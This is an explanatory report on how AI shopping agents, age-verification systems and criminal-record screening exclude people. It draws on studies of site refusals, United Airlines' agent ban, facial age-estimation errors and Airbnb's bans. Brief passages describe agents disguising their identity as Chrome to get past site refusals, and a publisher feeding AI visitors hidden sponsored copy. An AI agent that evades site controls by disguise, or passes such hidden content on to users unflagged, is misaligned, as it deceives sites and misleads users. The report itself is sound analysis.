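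Websites' refusals of AI agents are another case of correlated exclusion. Chen, Chen and Karray tested eight AI names, and 726 sites refused all eight. If sites had decided about each name independently, we would expect fewer than one site to do so. A traveller whose agent cannot open a page would therefore often do no better with another unverified agent.

Smaller sites refused the assistants' fetchers less often, at 8 to 11 per cent of the 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000th and one millionth in popularity. A family guesthouse is more likely to belong to this group, or to have no site at all. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large network now blocks bots it classes as agents by default on pages with advertisements on new domains. A guesthouse that sets up a website with a few ads could therefore turn agents away without its owner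 knowing.

### What users hear after a refusal

An assistant that cannot open a page may still produce an answer. Chen, Chen and Karray had six open models, none from the newest generation, write short summaries of 38 pages that had refused an agent and describe what each site offered. Each model did this once from the page a browser received and once from the refusal notice. Another model judged whether a user would come away with materially different information. Because pages also change between visits, the researchers subtracted how often the answers differed between two ordinary browser visits. After that adjustment, refusals raised the share of pages with materially different answers by 83 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model.

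A model would not be expected to describe a shop from an error message, so the result mostly confirms that the models had no other information. A real assistant might find the information on another site, or tell the user that the page would not open. Searching other sites helps the user but not necessarily the seller, since the assistant may find a competitor.

Sites can also admit an agent but show it a different page from the one a browser gets. ChatGPT-User received an altered page on 4.6 per cent of sites, but the unknown bot did on 2.9 per cent, so most of these alterations had little to do with AI. The researchers found only four sites that addressed text to AI systems and withheld it from browsers. One of them, a major news publisher, gave every AI visitor a page containing a bank's sponsored copy. A user who asked an assistant to summarise the article would have had no reason to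 suspect that the page included advertising.

### Could anyone prove what the agent saw?

Even when an agent can get into a website, it may not be able to complete a purchase, and no one may be able to check later what it bought. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, of the company Evolutionairy AI, studied this from the seller's side, using one buying task for each of four large merchants: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. Three refused software that openly identified itself as automated. An AI assistant working inside a person's normal browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three of those sites.

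Even then, no merchant's pages were clear on every condition of the task. The resort quoted a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not say whether tax was extra, so the agent could not tell whether the room fitted a fixed budget. The airline promised penalty-free cancellation within 24 hours on one page but said on another that part of the fare was not refundable.

Suppose the traveller's agent books the room and the hotel later charges her more than she allowed. The agent may have kept a log of the page, but the hotel can object that the log shows only what the agent recorded. The researchers contrast this with stronger evidence, such as an offer signed by the hotel, which the hotel could not deny having made. An independent witness that captured the page could show that the hotel displayed those terms at that time. A payment company's record would confirm the amount and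 date, but not the refund conditions. At all four merchants, the only evidence before purchase was the agent's own record.

New payment protocols fill part of this gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digital signatures to record what the customer authorised, and requires the merchant to sign the checkout it offers. These signatures would help the traveller prove what she agreed to pay, but not that the signed basket matched what she had asked for. The protocol also works only with merchants that have adopted it.

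de Valois-Franklin and colleagues also tried to open the home pages of 555 sites belonging to clients of two large payment companies. They used two programs that announced themselves as automated, and neither could read the page at 105 sites, or 18.9 per cent. The share was 8.4 per cent in lodging, 29.2 per cent in retail and 42.9 per cent in travel, though the travel figure is based on only 35 sites.

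The merchant study's result and the one-in-five figure measure different things. The merchant study never tried the sites with an ordinary browser, so some of the 105 may have refused any visitor from the study's network or been down. Its programs also used an unfamiliar name, and in the other study sites refused the unknown bot far less often than ChatGPT-User. The four full assessments are even weaker evidence, because the AI assistant that judged the pages had also helped write the judging rules.

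### United Airlines bans agents

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines changed its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket, to forbid them from using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from the airline. It was the first American airline to do so, according to *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026). The new terms define an agent as software that acts even partly on its own, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", as quoted by the travel blogger Ben Schlappig in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026). United also reserved the right to cancel bookings that break the rule, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026).

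United Airlines gave its public reasons for restricting AI agents in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). It said that people who share their passwords with an assistant may expose personal information, and that the assistant might make unwanted purchases or spend their air miles. Automated actions could also break federal rules, such as the requirement that a human confirm at check-in that the bags contain no explosives or other banned items. United is applying the restrictions to travel agencies and price-comparison sites as well as its own website, and it encouraged other companies to consider similar measures.

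These reasons justify a narrower rule than the one United adopted. The check-in rule doesn't apply to booking, so a passenger could have an agent book the flight and later answer the question about her bags herself. Sharing a password is dangerous, but an agent can search for flights without one. An agent needs a name and a payment method to book, as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) points out, but so does a human travel agent.

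A commercial motive best fits the whole ban. According to Cross, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has talked about wanting to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. His concern is reasonable, since assistants can favour the airlines that pay them. But a customer might want an intermediary that compares United with its rivals, and the ban makes that harder. Schlappig was sceptical that United introduced the ban for its customers' benefit, and warned that the wording could also cover tools that help people find seats to buy with air miles.

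United's statement refers to "unauthorized" agents, so the airline could approve some later. If it does, it will decide which assistants can sell its flights, and a small developer may have a harder time getting approval than OpenAI or Google.

### Permission from the customer or from the site

United's customers can give an agent permission to use their accounts, but United has now refused permission. American courts have not settled whose permission counts. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues report that in August 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside customers' accounts. They do not name the parties, but the facts fit Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the agent in its Comet browser. A preliminary injunction restrains one side while a case continues, so cancelling it does not establish that agents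 have a right to shop on a site that objects.

The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to use a user-agent string that would have identified its software as an active AI agent. Developers have a strong reason to avoid such strings. When Chen, Chen and Karray had the same software identify itself as Chrome instead of using AI names, 61 per cent of the refusals disappeared. An agent that identifies itself honestly therefore loses access to some sites unless it can prove its identity. If courts punished developers for disguising their agents while sites kept refusing unverified ones, independent developers would have few options.

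### Who loses when sites refuse

Most people whose agent cannot book a flight can book it themselves with a few minutes' delay, but someone who cannot easily use the website may not get the flight at all. A blind person might rely on an agent because her screen reader copes badly with a seat map, and a person who cannot control a mouse might need an agent to click for him. United's definition covers them both, even if they approve every step. They may be able to phone the airline instead, but a person who has difficulty speaking might not. Neither of the two measurement studies looked at disabled users, so it is unclear how many people are in this position.

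People who use a less common agent are also at a disadvantage. Large companies own published address ranges, so they can prove that a request came from them, while someone running an open-source agent on a home computer usually cannot. Chen, Chen and Karray suggest that agents attach a digital signature to their requests, which sites could check even if the developer owns no range of addresses. This would fix refusals caused by impostors, but not refusals by companies such as United that do not want agents at all.

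Sellers that block agents also lose, although they may think it is worth it because agents skip the advertisements and add-ons that pay for the website. A small hotel that blocks agents may lose a guest to a large booking site that has an agreement with the agent's maker, and then pay commission to get the guest back.

### The hope that agents could prevent discrimination

In *Private Again* (2026), Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Hanwen Chang argue that AI agents, which can shut people out, could also protect them. They imagine an agent that shops for someone without revealing their identity. It opens its own account, pays with a single-use virtual card or cryptocurrency, and sends the goods to a parcel locker, so the shop cannot link the purchase to the person's name, home or earlier orders.

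Much online discrimination depends on that information. A shop can charge more in certain postcodes, or show different products to people whose browsing history suggests a particular race, but it has to treat customers alike if it knows nothing about them. Mukherjee and Chang want to withhold proxies such as location and spending as well as race itself.

They also warn that hiding users would make discrimination almost impossible to prove. To show disparate treatment, a customer normally has to find someone in a similar position but outside her group whom the seller treated better, and show that the seller knew or guessed which group each of them belonged to. To show disparate impact, she needs figures on how a rule affected different groups of customers. If the seller's records contain only anonymous agents, she has neither kind of evidence.

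The case could fail before trial. Since Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a federal complaint has had to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. A customer may need the company's records to meet this test, but she usually gets access to them only after her complaint passes it. Anonymity would also make it difficult to run programs that help particular groups, such as contracts set aside for minority-owned businesses, because the agent does not reveal who qualifies at the point of sale.

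The loss of proof matters less for disparate treatment, since a seller that really cannot tell its customers apart cannot treat black customers worse because they are black. A neutral rule is a harder case. If a shop refuses all prepaid cards, and people in one ethnic group use them more than others, anonymity does not stop the rule from excluding them. It also removes the names and addresses that a researcher might have used to estimate who was affected.

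The company that runs the agent would still have some evidence, because it knows its users and could know which purchases failed. Mukherjee and Chang propose that agent companies keep records that only a judge could open. The proposal is aimed at fraud and other abuse, but the same records might show which groups a shop's rule had turned away. The company would then hold both the customer's private information and her evidence against the shop.

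### Addresses, cards and identity checks

An agent can hide its user's identity only if nothing else about the purchase reveals it. Mukherjee and Chang concede this in a footnote, which mentions shipping addresses, payment data, device fingerprints, and links between sessions.

Someone using an anonymous agent can keep their home address from a bookseller by having the book sent to a parcel locker, if there is one nearby. But a company needs the address to deliver a sofa or a hot meal, or to drive someone home. These are also the services where companies are most likely to refuse people because of where they live, so an anonymous agent gives the least protection against the exclusion closest to redlining.

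A single-use card number prevents a shop from linking two purchases, but American banks must verify who their customers are, so the traveller still has to identify herself to the card's issuer. If the bank treats her unfairly, the agent cannot help. Some sellers will also refuse the card, as the hotel did when it wanted a credit card for its deposit.

Identity protocols could help or harm her, depending on what they identify. A signed request can prove which company's software is visiting, so a site could admit a genuine agent without learning who is using it. A signed payment authorisation records a particular person's consent, so its privacy depends on who can see the record. But Mukherjee and Chang assume an agent that passes for an ordinary shopper. Once the agent has to declare itself, any shop that wants to know its customers can refuse it.

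They expect many shops to ban agents, because customer profiles are worth money. They compare such a ban to the pass laws that required free black people in early America to carry papers. That comparison goes too far, since people who could not produce papers risked jail or enslavement, while most shoppers whose agents are refused can still use the website themselves. They make a stronger, narrower point that a shop that insists on knowing its customers can again discriminate among them, even if it bans agents for some other reason.

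Websites can also have honest reasons to want the name of an agent's user. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that the law on human agents encourages them to disclose whom they represent. The other party can then decide whether to do business with that person, and everyone knows who is liable if something goes wrong. Someone who rents out a room in her own home has a better claim to know her guest's name than an online bookshop has to know its customer's.

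Even if sellers could learn nothing about a user, her agent would still have information about her. The restaurant audit found that GPT-4o-mini suggested more expensive restaurants to richer people even when everyone had the same budget. An agent could therefore hide a poor user's income from every restaurant and still leave out the one she would have liked. Protection from sellers would also go mainly to people who can pay for a good agent and know how to set it up, and Mukherjee and Chang worry that discrimination would then concentrate on those who remain visible to sellers. They suggest publicly funding such agents or requiring large platforms to provide them free.

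## Age limits and the errors of age checks

Some sellers need to know a customer's age even when her agent hides everything else about her. An online wine shop has to find out whether a buyer is old enough, and many governments now want social media companies to check their users' ages too. An age limit is easier to defend than a rule that depends on race, since nearly everyone agrees that ten-year-olds should not buy wine. But every way of checking age remotely either requires something that some people lack or gets some ages wrong.

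### Where age decides

American car hire companies commonly refuse drivers under 20 or 21 and charge those under 25 extra, and some companies in Ireland refuse drivers over about 75. Many American hotels accept only guests aged 21 or older, while Airbnb lets people book from age 18. Uber requires ordinary account holders to be at least 18 and offers supervised accounts to teenagers in some places. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has similar rules and in 2025 opened supervised accounts to 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix.

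Car hire companies rarely get a customer's age wrong, because the driver has to show a licence anyway. If one refuses a nineteen-year-old traveller, the reason is its age limit rather than an error. If her AI agent misses a minimum age in a hotel's terms, she may learn about the rule at the front desk, after she has paid. A robotaxi has no driver to notice that a passenger is twelve, so the company depends on whatever it checked when the customer opened the account.

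Social media companies and chatbot makers have mostly checked age by asking people to type in a birth date, which any child can make up. Regulators increasingly want stronger checks.

### What each check asks for

Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, distinguish four approaches: verifying an age against a record, estimating it from a face, inferring it from behaviour, and relying on a parent. The first three place different demands on the user:

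| Method | What the person needs | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A passport or driving licence, and a camera | People without documents, or unwilling to send them |
| Digital credential | A phone app that has already confirmed their age | People without a suitable phone, or without the document that sets up the app |
| Bank record | An account in their own name | People without a bank account |
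| Face estimate | A camera | Adults who look young |
| Inference from behaviour | An account with some history | Adults whose habits resemble a teenager's |

Digital credentials protect privacy best. The European Union's age-checking app uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a person prove she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday. But Kolas (2026) points out in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that she has to set up the app with a government document or something similar, so it does little for someone without one. A security consultant also claimed to have hacked a public version of the app in under two minutes.

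People whom software judges too young from their faces usually have to prove their age another way, which in Britain often means photo ID. About 94 per cent of UK residents aged 16 and over have a passport or driving licence, but 150,000 16- and 17-year-olds have neither, according to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). Documents that people send in can also be stolen. Kolas describes how hackers got about 70,000 government IDs from a contractor of the chat service Discord. Users had sent them in to appeal after software wrongly flagged them as possible minors.

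### What an error of three years does

The US standards institute NIST has tested age-estimation software since 2014. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on one set of visa photographs, the best algorithm's estimates were off by an average of 4.3 years in 2014 and 3.1 years a decade later.

If the errors follow a normal curve, their standard deviation is the mean error multiplied by √(π/2), or about 3.9 years. The share of people of age *a* whom the software estimates to be at or above a pass mark *T* is then

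1 − Φ((*T* − *a*)/3.9),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. For a 16-year-old and a pass mark of 18, (18 − 16)/3.9 is 0.51, and about 30 per cent of the curve lies above that point. A site with a legal limit of 18 would therefore let in nearly a third of 16-year-olds.

Sites allow for errors in age checks by setting the pass mark well above the legal limit and sending everyone below it to another check. A mark of 25 has become standard for a limit of 18, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026).

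| True age | Passes a mark of 18 | Passes a mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 19 | 60% | 6% |
| 22 | 85% | 22% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

The higher mark stops nearly all the 16-year-olds, but it also sends 94 per cent of people the traveller's age, 78 per cent of 22-year-olds and 10 per cent of 30-year-olds to a further check. For her, a face scan mostly adds a step before a document check.

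Real software does worse than this at keeping children out. Hanaoka and colleagues' report, which NIST has kept updating, covered 33 algorithms by August 2025. With a pass mark of 25, they let through between 0.8 and 44 per cent of 16-year-olds. The median algorithm let through 4.7 per cent, nearly five times what the curve predicts, so very large errors seem to be more common than a normal curve allows. Mean error is a poor measure of these large errors, which matter most when a site sets its pass mark seven years above the age limit.

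An algorithm can also look convenient because it passes people too easily. Viante's algorithm sent only 3.6 per cent of adults to a second check, but it passed 26 per cent of 16-year-olds. Regula's algorithm sent 12.6 per cent of adults to a second check and passed 1.2 per cent of 16-year-olds. The adult figures weight every age from 18 to 71 equally, so a site with mostly young users would send a far larger share of its adult users to a second check.

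Age estimates for the same person can also change from one day to the next. NIST tested six algorithms on self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has taken one daily since 2000. All six tended to overestimate his age, and their estimates varied considerably between photographs, although he used the same pose and, for years, the same kind of camera. A young-looking adult might therefore fail a check one day and pass it the next.

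### Whose faces software gets wrong

In NIST's tests, errors were generally larger for women than for men. One algorithm from Yoti, a British age-checking company, judged 1.2 per cent of boys and 9 per cent of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older. There were exceptions, such as an algorithm from Neurotechnology that judged 25 per cent of boys and 18 per cent of girls to be that old.

The differences by region of birth were sometimes much bigger. With the age threshold set at 25, Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 6 per cent of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe but 84 per cent of those born in West Africa. Its second algorithm cut the West African figure to 10 per cent, but still passed 37 per cent of East Asian men, about the same as before. Regula's algorithm passed between 0 and 3 per cent in every region. The choice of supplier can therefore matter more than whether a site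 uses face estimates at all. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and the gaps between groups were still falling in the newest algorithms in May 2026.

These figures count children who pass the checks, and the pattern probably reverses for adults. If software overestimates the ages of West African men, a West African 17-year-old gets less protection, but a West African 22-year-old is less likely to need a passport to prove his age. An auditor who looks only at children might therefore miss the group whose adults the software most often delays.

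### Too young for a pension

Age checks can also fail older people. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) built an age estimator for Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which holds about 1.5 billion identities. Some people give a false age to claim benefits, and government auditors had found 57,394 people under 60 drawing old-age pensions.

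The researchers trained the software on 1.45 million enrolment photographs and tested it on another 283,000. Its mean error was 2.94 years, slightly better than the 3.1 years in NIST's visa test. But when the cutoff was an estimated age of 60, the software wrongly rejected 21.4 per cent of people who were 60 or older. That figure includes people in their seventies, who are easier to recognise as over 60, so the rate is presumably much higher for people who have just turned 60. With a cutoff of 18, the software wrongly rejected only 2.35 per cent of adults.

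The mean error hides this because the software is much more accurate with young faces. It was off by 0.75 years for children up to 5 and by about 3.8 years for people between 55 and 65. It also tended to underestimate the ages of people 60 and over, by 2.2 years on average, partly because its training photographs stopped at age 75.

Athar and colleagues also tried a margin on both sides of the limit. With a margin of 2.7 years, the software treats an estimate of 62.7 or more as over 60 and one below 57.3 as under 60, and it sends everyone in between to a document check. It still wrongly rejected 11 per cent of older people. A margin of six years cut this to 3.6 per cent.

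These figures could be too high, because the researchers treated the age on each person's identity record as the true one. If a 55-year-old had registered as 60 and the software estimated 55, the researchers would have counted a correct answer as a false rejection. They propose that the software only flag doubtful cases for an official, with enrolment continuing during the review. A pension office that relied on the estimate alone could turn away many people who had worked long enough to retire.

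### Australia, Britain and the European Union

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires companies to take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children off their platforms. A survey by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, found that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 per cent around the start of the ban to 42.1 per cent in March and April 2026. But 81.5 per cent had still used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another study, which found that 85 per cent of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using social media six months into the ban.

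Some of that use may be legal, because the law covers accounts, and children can often watch videos without one. The government mostly blames the companies. It plans to double the maximum penalties and give the regulator more power to demand evidence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia proposes stronger enforcement and higher penalties for under-16 social media ban*.

Britain plans a similar ban with a stricter standard for checks. Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms initial 11 social media sites* reports that the rules will start on 26 May 2027 and cover platforms including TikTok, YouTube and Discord. Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out which checks would be good enough in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). VPNLab.io reports that Ofcom accepts four methods for checks at 16: photo ID, digital identity services, banking information and facial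 age estimation. It accepts seven for checks at 18. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that many adults will also have to prove their age.

Errors in age estimates cause the most trouble for 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law allows in. If a platform kept the usual seven-year gap and set its pass mark at 23, an estimator with a mean error of 3.1 years would send 96 per cent of 16-year-olds to another check. A lower pass mark would let in more 14- and 15-year-olds. According to Rijo, Ofcom has acknowledged that few methods can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. The people most likely to need a document would therefore include the 150,000 teenagers who have neither of the usual ones.

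The European Union has no equivalent general duty to check ages. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms open to minors to protect them, but does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to identify minors. According to Lueks and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines still encourage effective age checks for higher-risk services such as pornography and gambling. The guidelines' criteria for a method include whether it excludes people, for instance because of a disability or their ethnic origin. Some countries are going further. Greece has an age limit of 15 for social media, and France, Portugal, Austria and Denmark planned limits for 2026.

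American states have focused their age-check laws on pornography. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws, and 16 of them named traditional identity documents as an accepted method, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025, treating the burden on adults as incidental to protecting children.

### Why check at all

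Age checks can be worthwhile even if many children get past them. An adult wrongly stopped usually loses a few minutes, while a child who gets through may see violent pornography or meet an adult who means harm. Partial success is more valuable on social media because children find it hard to leave a platform while their friends are on it, so each child who leaves makes it a little easier for others. In Australia, about one in five of the children with accounts no longer had one after the ban, although the survey relied on what children said and cannot show that the ban caused the whole fall.

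Age limits can harm children too. Lueks and colleagues point out that young people use social media to find information and talk to each other, so blocking their access may infringe their rights. A gay teenager in a small town could lose the only place where she can talk to people like her.

Adults without an identity document may never get past an age check, so the argument that adults lose only a few minutes also fails for them. A strict check is therefore easier to justify for pornography or gambling than for a service people need to book a room or get home. The risk of shutting these adults out is also a good reason to fund free identity documents before making them the fallback for everything.

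### How chatbots guess

AI companies have begun to infer ages from behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI started predicting which ChatGPT users were under 18 from signals such as their stated age, how long the account had existed and the times of day they were active. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers, which restrict sexual and violent material. An adult wrongly classed as a teenager can correct this by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18 and closes accounts it finds belong to minors. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

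Predictions like these can be quite accurate and still flag many adults. Suppose one user in ten is under 18, and the system flags 90 per cent of minors and 5 per cent of adults. Of every million users, it would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flagged would be adults. Mature students, or adults who use simple language because English is new to them, might be common among those adults, but checking this would require the company's own data.

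A wrong guess about age can affect more than what the chatbot will talk about. The restaurant audit found that models suggest different places to minors, so an adult mistaken for a minor could get different suggestions without noticing. If the company also stops minors from making purchases, its agent might refuse to book her a room.

### How an agent could prove its user's age

An agent has no face to scan, and checks that reject a photograph held up to the camera are meant to accept only a live person. The agent could pass on a scan of the traveller's passport, but then every shop she used would have a copy that it could lose. She could do each check herself, but that would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, especially for someone who uses one because of a disability.

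A digital credential is a better fit. The traveller could prove her age once to an app on her phone, and the agent could then show each seller a signed proof that she is over 18 without giving her name. An anonymous agent of the kind Mukherjee and Chang imagine could buy wine this way. The seller would still need some assurance that the proof belonged to the person the agent was working for, since an older brother could lend his credential. Requiring a fingerprint to unlock the credential for each purchase would make lending harder, but the brother could still approve the order himself.

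The company behind the agent could also vouch for her, using the age it had already predicted. That would be easy for users and cheap for sellers, but other companies would be treating a guess based on her behaviour as proof of her age. If ChatGPT wrongly predicted that she was sixteen and fifty shops relied on that prediction, all fifty would refuse her. A credential issuer's error could spread as far, but she could at least take her passport to the issuer and point to the wrong date.

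## Criminal records and platform bans

Courts, police forces and private companies all keep versions of an American's criminal record. These versions often disagree, and no single document settles which is right. Companies that send strangers into people's homes and cars buy reports drawn from these sources, which can contain errors or accurately list something trivial. Both problems can affect many people, since as many as one in three Americans have been arrested or charged with a crime, according to The Appeal's *Background Check Industry Profits Off 'Digital Punishment,' Despite Flawed Data*.

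### From the courthouse to the ban

A criminal record starts with an arrest or a court case. Governments release these records cheaply, and data brokers combine them into larger databases. According to the R Street Institute (2018), screening companies then search courts, state records and the brokers' databases, usually by name, date of birth and Social Security number. They tend to use the cheapest data, which is often arrest data from before any verdict.

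Airbnb sends a guest's details to a screening company and decides how to act on its report. From 2016 it used Inflection Risk Solutions, which advertised more than a million checks a month, each taking under 0.3 seconds, according to Vice's *Banished for an Unleashed Dog*. Inflection looked for charges tied to a person's name, birth date and phone number, CBS News reports.

A name and a birth date may not be enough to identify one person. Suppose 40,000 living Americans share a name, and their births are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. On average, each of them shares a birth date with nearly two of the others. A phone number can help tell them apart only if the court record contains one.

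GAO's *Ridesharing and Taxi Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, compares these name searches with FBI fingerprint checks. The FBI says its matching is more than 99.6 per cent accurate, but a private company can use its database only through a state agency and under a law that allows it. Name searches are quicker and find cases in which the police took no fingerprints. They can also attach a stranger's record to the applicant, and the industry has not agreed on what counts as a match. According to the industry's trade association, all its members use AI in the process, with some human involvement. Matching software may also search for common nicknames, which finds more true records but probably more false ones too.

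Fingerprints establish whose record it is, but the record may be wrong. The Appeal cites two reports that found that between 50 and 80 per cent of FBI records were at least partly inaccurate or incomplete. It also describes a study in which the sociologists Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart compared state records with two private databases for 101 people. A person's history matched across all three sources only 8 per cent of the time. The private databases contained charges that appeared nowhere else, including 14 for murder or manslaughter.

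An error of this kind led to Tony Taylor's ban. In 2014 he carried his licensed handgun into Minneapolis City Hall, which also houses a courthouse, not realising that this was a felony. He pleaded guilty on terms that would reduce the crime to a misdemeanour after three years' probation, which he completed. In 2020 Inflection reported him as a violent felon, and Airbnb banned him permanently. Taylor and nearly 1,000 other Minnesotans sued, and Inflection agreed to pay $4 million to nearly 40,000 people across the country, or about $100 each.

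### Which offences count

Airbnb gave Quartz its rules in 2018, and Airbnb's *Implications of background checks* later set out much the same list:

| Offence | Ban |
|---|---|
| Murder, rape, terrorism, child molestation | Permanent |
| Felony burglary, felony larceny | 14 years |
| Fraud, property damage | 7 years |
| Marijuana possession, disorderly conduct | None |

The company told Quartz that it ranked offences using the federal sentencing guidelines, then adjusted the ranking for its business by treating violent offences more severely than drug offences. Sentencing guidelines are an odd basis for this because they help a judge decide how much punishment a crime deserves, while a host wants to know how likely a guest is to do harm now.

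That likelihood depends a great deal on how much time has passed. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call a criminal record a strong indicator that someone will offend again, citing a 2006 study by Megan Kurlychek and others. But that study also found that after six or seven years without a new offence, about half the length of a 14-year ban, people with an old record were about as likely to offend as people with none.

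Airbnb's current policy, *Criminal convictions and proceedings*, has no list of offences or fixed periods. It also covers people accused in an ongoing case, who may never be convicted. In other ways it is more generous than the older rules. Airbnb now promises to tell people, in general terms, why it removed them and where the information came from, and it considers evidence of rehabilitation such as steady work or letters of recommendation. Without a list, though, neither a traveller nor an AI agent planning her trip can work out in advance whether Airbnb will accept her.

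### A possession charge and a loose dog

In 2022 Airbnb banned Bethany Hallam, a councillor in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, while she was trying to book a stay in Miami. She assumed the reason was a nine-year-old misdemeanour case for drug possession and drunk driving, according to Vice's *Airbnb Banned, Then Reinstated, A Councilperson for a Nine-Year-Old Misdemeanor*. She posted Airbnb's message on Twitter, where it spread quickly, and the company reinstated her after what it called an "evidence based appeals process".

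A woman whom Vice calls Ashley had no such audience. In 2013 her dog got out of her house, and she signed what she thought was a ticket and paid a fine. She had received two misdemeanours, because the dog was neither registered nor on a leash. The Census Bureau later gave her a security clearance, but Airbnb banned her and rejected her appeal within hours.

Airbnb directed Ashley to Inflection, which could correct mistakes in her record but had no say over the ban. Her record was accurate, so Inflection could not help her. Airbnb told Vice that people who dispute the decision rather than the facts can appeal directly to the company, but Ashley had already tried that. Airbnb reversed its decision after Vice asked about the case.

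Steven, a host in the south-eastern United States, had three misdemeanours, one of them for a missing tail light. Airbnb cancelled his guests' bookings and rejected his appeal, then apologised and paid him $1,366 after Vice got in touch. These people all spoke to a journalist, so their cases show how the appeals process could fail but not how often it did. Airbnb would not tell Vice how many people it had checked.

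Airbnb banned Zac Smith over a drug possession conviction, but he pointed out that he could still stay in Airbnb homes because his wife now made the bookings. Airbnb also bans people who "are likely to travel" with someone it has removed, which prevents this workaround but also excludes people with no criminal record. Vice's *Airbnb Is Banning People Who Are 'Closely Associated' With Already-Banned Users* describes a woman named Amanda who paid for a house with the credit card of her boyfriend, who had a conviction for what she called a white-collar offence. Airbnb rejected her appeal against the ban, and later told Vice that it would reinstate her if her boyfriend won his appeal.

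Airbnb gives a more persuasive example, in which it removes a guest for a serious safety incident, then removes a second account that books the same stay with the same card. Amanda's booking also involved a shared card, but there was no incident.

### A hypothetical million guests

As with age predictions, even an accurate check can wrongly flag many people, because most guests have no disqualifying record. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform checks a million guests, 5 per cent of whom have a disqualifying record. The check catches 99 per cent of those guests and wrongly matches 1 per cent of everyone else.

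| | Guests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualifying record | 50,000 | 49,500 |
| No disqualifying record | 950,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 59,000 |

Of the 59,000 people flagged, 9,500 are innocent, or about 16 per cent. If *p* is the share of guests with a disqualifying record, *c* the share of those the check catches and *e* the share of other guests it wrongly matches, the innocent share of those flagged is

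(1 − *p*)*e* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*e*].

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only 1 per cent of guests had a disqualifying record, the same check would flag 9,900 people with such a record and 9,900 without one. A platform that narrows its rules to serious crimes therefore bans fewer people, but a larger share of its flags are mistakes unless it also improves its matching. Human review of every flag before a ban would matter more under narrow rules, and there would be fewer flags to check.

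The 16 per cent includes only people matched to the wrong record. Ashley and Hallam would be among the 49,500 people the check flagged correctly, if the platform's rules covered their offences.

### Airbnb's critics and its safety argument

The ACLU (2020) and five other organisations wrote to Airbnb's founders, asking the company to stop using criminal records in the United States altogether. They argued that the records reflect whom the police choose to arrest as well as who commits crimes. In 2016 black Americans were about 13 per cent of the population and 27 per cent of those arrested. The organisations also compared the 33 per cent of black men with a felony conviction with 8 per cent of the whole population. That comparison exaggerates the racial gap, since men of every race have more convictions than women, but the gap is still large.

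The letter also points out that Airbnb operated in more than 191 countries but ran background checks in only a few of them, although crime in the United States was no worse than in other developed countries. Airbnb may have checked Americans simply because their records are easy to buy, which would not show that the checks made anyone safer.

Coalition members had been meeting Airbnb's senior staff for two years by then, according to the ACLU. In 2018 the company had admitted to Quartz that it had no system for evaluating each person properly, and the 2020 letter still included a complaint that Airbnb had not explained its appeals process. By 2022 Airbnb still used criminal records, but it had an appeals process that considered a person's age at conviction, the number of convictions and the time since the last one.

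Airbnb justifies screening on the grounds that its hosts hand their keys to strangers. Vice writes that the company reportedly receives thousands of sexual assault allegations a year, and that a mass shooting in 2019 led it to crack down on parties. Hosts' interests also matter, particularly those of hosts who rent out a room in their own home. But the argument holds only if old records predict who will cause harm during a stay, and Airbnb has published no figures on whether they do.

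### Screening Uber drivers

The evidence is better for ride-hailing. GAO found that 45 states and Washington, D.C., require criminal background checks for drivers. Three companies counted about 4,600 sexual assaults of the most serious kinds connected with their trips in 2019. But GAO cites a 2016 report that found no empirical studies of whether the checks protect passengers.

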